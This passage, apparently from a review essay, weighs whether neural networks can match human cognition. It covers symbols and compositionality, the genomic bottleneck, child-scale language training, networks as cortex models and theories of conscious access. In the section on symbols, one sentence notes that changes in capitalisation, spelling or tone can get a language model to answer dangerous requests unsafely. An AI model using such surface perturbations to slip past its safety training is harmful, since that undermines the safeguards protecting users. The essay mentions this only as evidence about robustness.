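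A feature that is active for one thing in many contexts passes the test of invariance, as a concept cell does. It can also be active alongside other features, but adding features together doesn't assign them to roles, so recombination is only partly established. Most features being at zero is poor evidence of categorical structure, because the sparsity penalty pushes them to zero and the strengths of the rest can vary continuously.

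Researchers could test whether the "dog as agent" feature is one of the model's own parts or a mixture of "dog" and "agent" by strengthening it while the model reads about a cat that bites someone. If it is a single part, the change should affect only what the model does with dogs. If it is a mixture, the change should also affect how the model treats the cat's role.

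## What the evidence implies for reproducing human-like cognition in machines

A machine could resemble a human mind in what it can do, in how it does it, or in having experiences. One kind of likeness doesn't guarantee another. A pocket calculator is better than people at long division, but it works differently, and nobody thinks it has experiences. A machine that closely copied human reasoning would also copy human mistakes, so it would be worse than the calculator at long division. An argument against one kind of likeness may therefore not apply to another.

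### The argument from symbols

According to one argument, thought requires reusable units that combine by rule, artificial networks have no such units, and so no network can match human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected networks without symbols to have gaps in what they could understand, like someone who has memorised a phrase book.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that recent networks have far fewer of these gaps. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training data. In one analysis, about 67% of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training text. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but they sometimes give a property to the wrong object,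 which is a failure of binding.

Mathematical proof is a harder test, because every step must follow by rule and one bad step can invalidate the proof. In 2026, AI systems produced long proofs that software checked step by step, so it is no longer plausible that networks cannot reason at length according to rules. But a checked proof shows only that the result is correct, not whether the network represented the rules or made many attempts until one passed.

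Defenders of symbols can reply that networks learned these abilities from symbols. The networks' training data include language, computer code and mathematics, and some networks also practise on problems whose answers a symbolic program checks. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks behave in human-like ways only after training on data from symbolic systems. The original argument still fails, because a skill learned from others is still a real skill, and children learn language and arithmetic from other people too. But this reliance on symbolic data limits what the networks' success can explain about people, who invented algebra without any algebra to learn from. Networks trained on as much language as a child hears, or on video from a child's viewpoint, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

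Griffiths and colleagues propose a compromise based on the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis. One level describes the problem a system solves, and another describes how the system solves it. For example, the rules of arithmetic define the right answer to a sum, but a child counting on fingers and a shopkeeper using an abacus reach it by different processes. Griffiths and colleagues suggest using symbols to describe the problems minds solve, and networks to describe how brains approximate the solutions. Like Smolensky's account, this could explain why human reasoning only roughly follows rules. For instance, when people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid, their knowledge of the world interferes.

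The compromise probably separates the two levels too neatly. The attention heads that handle variables are part of a language model's process, and the patterns for strokes in the monkey's premotor cortex are part of the brain's. Griffiths and colleagues allow for such findings, saying that anyone who thinks the process itself is symbolic now needs new kinds of evidence or an account of how networks implement symbols. The findings inside networks suggest that the argument from symbols is weaker in its claim that networks lack symbols than in its claim that thought needs them.

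Networks may still use symbols less reliably than people do. Changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request unsafely. Griffiths and colleagues also describe a circuit that identifies the recipient in a sentence. Given a text in which John and Mary are in a shop and John hands over a drink, the circuit supplies Mary's name, but small changes in syntax make it fail.

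### The argument from hardwiring

Animals start life with structured brains, whereas most artificial networks start with random connection strengths. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that this initial structure is why animals need so little training. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

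Inborn wiring has to pass from parent to offspring through the genome, which is too small to list every connection in a human brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, each of which is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits of information. That makes 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. To specify where one connection goes, the genome would have to pick out one neuron in 100 billion, which takes

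log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits.

All the connections together would take 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Small animals don't have this problem. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the example of a worm with 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect to which needs at most 302 × 302 bits, or about 91,000, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million.

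Human genes must therefore specify rules for wiring rather than a list of connections. A rule such as "connect to your nearest neighbours" can build a network of any size. This makes inborn rings and maps easier to explain than a large inborn stock of symbols, each with its own wiring. A few detailed inborn circuits are still possible, since the genome's 6 billion bits could specify about 160 million connections if they specified nothing else. If the disputed number units in untrained networks are real, some useful structure may not need its own instructions.

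Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules could produce a working network. Their "genome" was a small network that received labels for two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. It had 1,973 adjustable numbers and generated the connections of a network with 636,010, which had to recognise handwritten digits. The larger network was right 94% of the time before further training, compared with 10% for random connections and 98% for a fully trained network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that a simple generating network can also produce working connections for a network with feedback.

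The compression in the digit experiment was 322-fold, far short of 600,000-fold. The researchers also adjusted the genome to match the connections of trained networks, whereas animals cannot write what they learn into their genes. Even so, the experiment shows that a compact set of rules can encode a skill as specific as reading digits.

But the inherited wiring did not generally make learning faster. In a test with photographs of things like cars and cats, the networks started with higher scores, then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached those scores by training. Inherited wiring did speed up learning when the researchers reused the early layers' wiring for a new task, reading house numbers. A network with an inherited first layer reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 for one whose first layer was copied from a trained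 network. Inborn structure can explain why a foal walks within hours of birth, but it may not be enough to explain why children learn so quickly.

Zador also gives the best reply to the argument from hardwiring. Training an artificial network combines the roles of evolution and learning, so it could equally be called "supervised evolution". A machine can therefore acquire in training what an animal inherits. In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since made that judgement out of date on many tests of language and reasoning, without any built-in wiring for grammar. Inborn structure is therefore not the only route to human-level performance, although it may be necessary for learning as people do.

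### Learning from a child's share of language

Language models need far more data than children. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that children receive 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while large language models often train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion.

Researchers have therefore trained models on child-sized amounts of text. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, teams compete to train the best model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the results. The most common test presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. People score about 90%, and guessing would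 give 50%.

The models did much worse on the kinds of grammar that matter most in the dispute over whether grammar is innate. To turn "The dog that can bark is sleeping" into a question, a speaker must move "is", the verb of the main clause, not "can", which comes first. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to learn such rules without inborn constraints on grammar. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, models trained on fewer than 100 million words hardly did better than chance at forming questions.

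Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results neither refute Chomsky's argument nor prove that inborn grammar is necessary. Another kind of network might succeed with the same data. Many models also have the advantage of going through their text up to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once, but the child has the advantage of seeing what people are talking about. Training the models on speech to children instead of Wikipedia made no consistent difference, which suggests that children either get something from their surroundings that these models do not or learn in a different way.

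Recordings from children's homes provide a smaller but more realistic dataset. Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, containing about 2.8 million words and word parts. One model scored 67% on a grammar test and 50%, no better than guessing, on a test of everyday knowledge. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) cautions that even a larger collection of 4.67 million words is much less than a child hears, so these scores do not measure what a model would achieve with a child's full experience.

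Children also get better at learning as they grow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words used by 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to

(age)^κ.

If κ is 1, each month of listening adds as much as any other, and the odds grow by a factor of 24/18, or 1.33, between 18 and 24 months. The estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ = 11, the odds grow by a factor of (24/18)¹¹, or about 24, over the same period. In GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was about 1.

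Frank suggests that the acceleration may occur because children's memory and speed of processing improve, and because they use words they already know to work out new ones. If children learn faster because their brains mature, the advantage is inborn even though it appears after birth. But if they are learning how to learn, machines might do so too, as Lake and Baroni's network did by practising on many small grammars. Frank's analysis can't separate these explanations, because it fits a curve to vocabulary growth without changing anything that might cause it.

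Researchers have also tried teaching networks words from a child's point of view. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a model that learned to link words to objects from 61 hours of head-camera recordings from one child, though it remains unclear how robust this learning is. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) gave a network a built-in tendency to pick out and follow objects, which raised accuracy on such recordings by 2.6 percentage points over the earlier model. So far, this kind of built-in structure has closed little of the gap with children.

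### Networks as models of the cortex

Other researchers point to similarities, arguing that a network whose activity resembles the brain's may work in the same way. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* notes that networks trained to recognise images develop receptive fields like those along the visual pathway, and networks trained to navigate develop units like grid cells. Features from object-recognition networks also predict how face cells respond to ordinary objects. Language models that predict the next word can estimate how unexpected each word is, and Bazin and colleagues point out that these estimates help predict reading times, eye movements and brain activity.

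Accurate predictions of a neuron's firing are weaker evidence than they seem that a network and the brain share a method. Researchers usually fit a separate set of weights to connect the network to each neuron, and they often average the neuron's firing over its whole response. Suppose a neuron responds to Anna's face by firing 30 times a second for the first half of its response and 10 times a second for the second half, and does the reverse for Beth's. The average is 20 for both faces. A model that gives 20 for both predicts the averages perfectly but misses the difference in timing, which is all that distinguishes the two responses.

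The switch in the code of face cells is an example of this problem. Convolutional networks, which researchers often use as models of the visual pathway, keep the same tuning throughout, so they do not reproduce the change at about 100 milliseconds. Grace Lindsay of New York University told The Transmitter that neuroscientists should abandon strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell always responds to particular stimuli in the same way. The researchers who discovered the switch still used features from an artificial network to describe their pictures. A network can therefore provide useful dimensions for describing a brain's code even if it does not reproduce how that code changes.

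This mismatch counts only against networks with fixed tuning. Engineers could build networks whose tuning changes over time, and Doris Tsao, one of the researchers behind the face study, suggests that the brain's changing code could serve as a model for AI. But a more brain-like design will not necessarily perform better. In the BabyLM results, the models that scored highest on grammar had all been trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides. A listener can't do this, because the later words haven't been spoken yet.

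### Whether a discrete code would make a machine conscious

A machine could match human performance, and even work as people do, and it could still be unclear whether it has experiences. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (Yang, 2026) proposes a link between neural codes and one part of consciousness, conscious access, which is the ability to report something and reason about it. In this account, the brain uses a continuous code for perception and movement and a discrete code for symbols, and conscious access occurs when it translates the first into the second. For example, many slightly different views of dogs become a single symbol for "dog". Mental imagery reverses the process, turning a symbol back into an approximate sensory pattern.

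The proposal makes testable predictions. When someone consciously recognises a picture, neural patterns for things in the same category should become more alike, while patterns for different categories stay apart. For example, in visual areas the distance between neural patterns might be 4 for two dogs and 6 for a dog and a cat, while in areas with a discrete code the distances might be 1 and 6. This change should take a measurable time and be weaker or absent when the person fails to report the same picture.

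Yang cites concept cells as evidence of a discrete code, and they do respond more strongly when a patient recognises a picture. But they also respond in a graded way to related things, and they become active again during sleep. Hippocampal neurons even distinguished categories of words in patients under general anaesthesia. Yang could answer that a discrete pattern alone is not enough for conscious access, which requires the continuous and discrete codes to be active together and matched to each other.

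Yang describes a language model as a very large continuous system that has learned to imitate what humans produce with symbols. The failures Yang cites, such as mistakes with long numbers, come from studies from 2018 and 2021 and are poor evidence about current models. Yang also claims that a continuous network cannot even approximate the useful properties of a discrete code. This claim is hard to reconcile with the variables that researchers have found and altered inside language models.

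It is also unclear what would count as the right kind of translation in a machine. At each step, a language model turns a continuous vector into a word or part of a word, then turns it back into a vector. Even a digital thermometer turns a continuous temperature into digits. Among other conditions, Yang's account requires the system to form its symbols from its own experience, combine them by rule and connect them back to perception and action. These conditions would exclude the thermometer and probably today's language models. But they are conditions for access, and Yang sets aside the question of why any physical process should be accompanied by conscious experience, which philosophers call the hard problem.

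Integrated information theory, a rival account, holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical organisation, not on the format of its code. As Yang describes it, the theory identifies consciousness with integrated information (Φ), a measure of how much more information a system generates as a whole than its parts do separately. Φ depends on how the system's physical parts affect one another, so two computers could run the same program and give the same answers but differ in consciousness because their circuits are organised differently.

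The two accounts also make different predictions about brains. Yang expects activity to become simpler and more categorical at the moment of conscious access, and reads integrated information theory as predicting that it will become richer. Experiments may not easily settle which is right. Yang notes that supporters of integrated information theory and of another rival theory published a joint test in 2025, and both sides interpreted the results as partly in their favour.

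Even if a discrete code appeared every time a person became aware of something, experiments on people could not show whether a machine with the same code but a different physical organisation would have any experience. In people, the code would always occur in living brain tissue, so the experiments could not test the code without the tissue.
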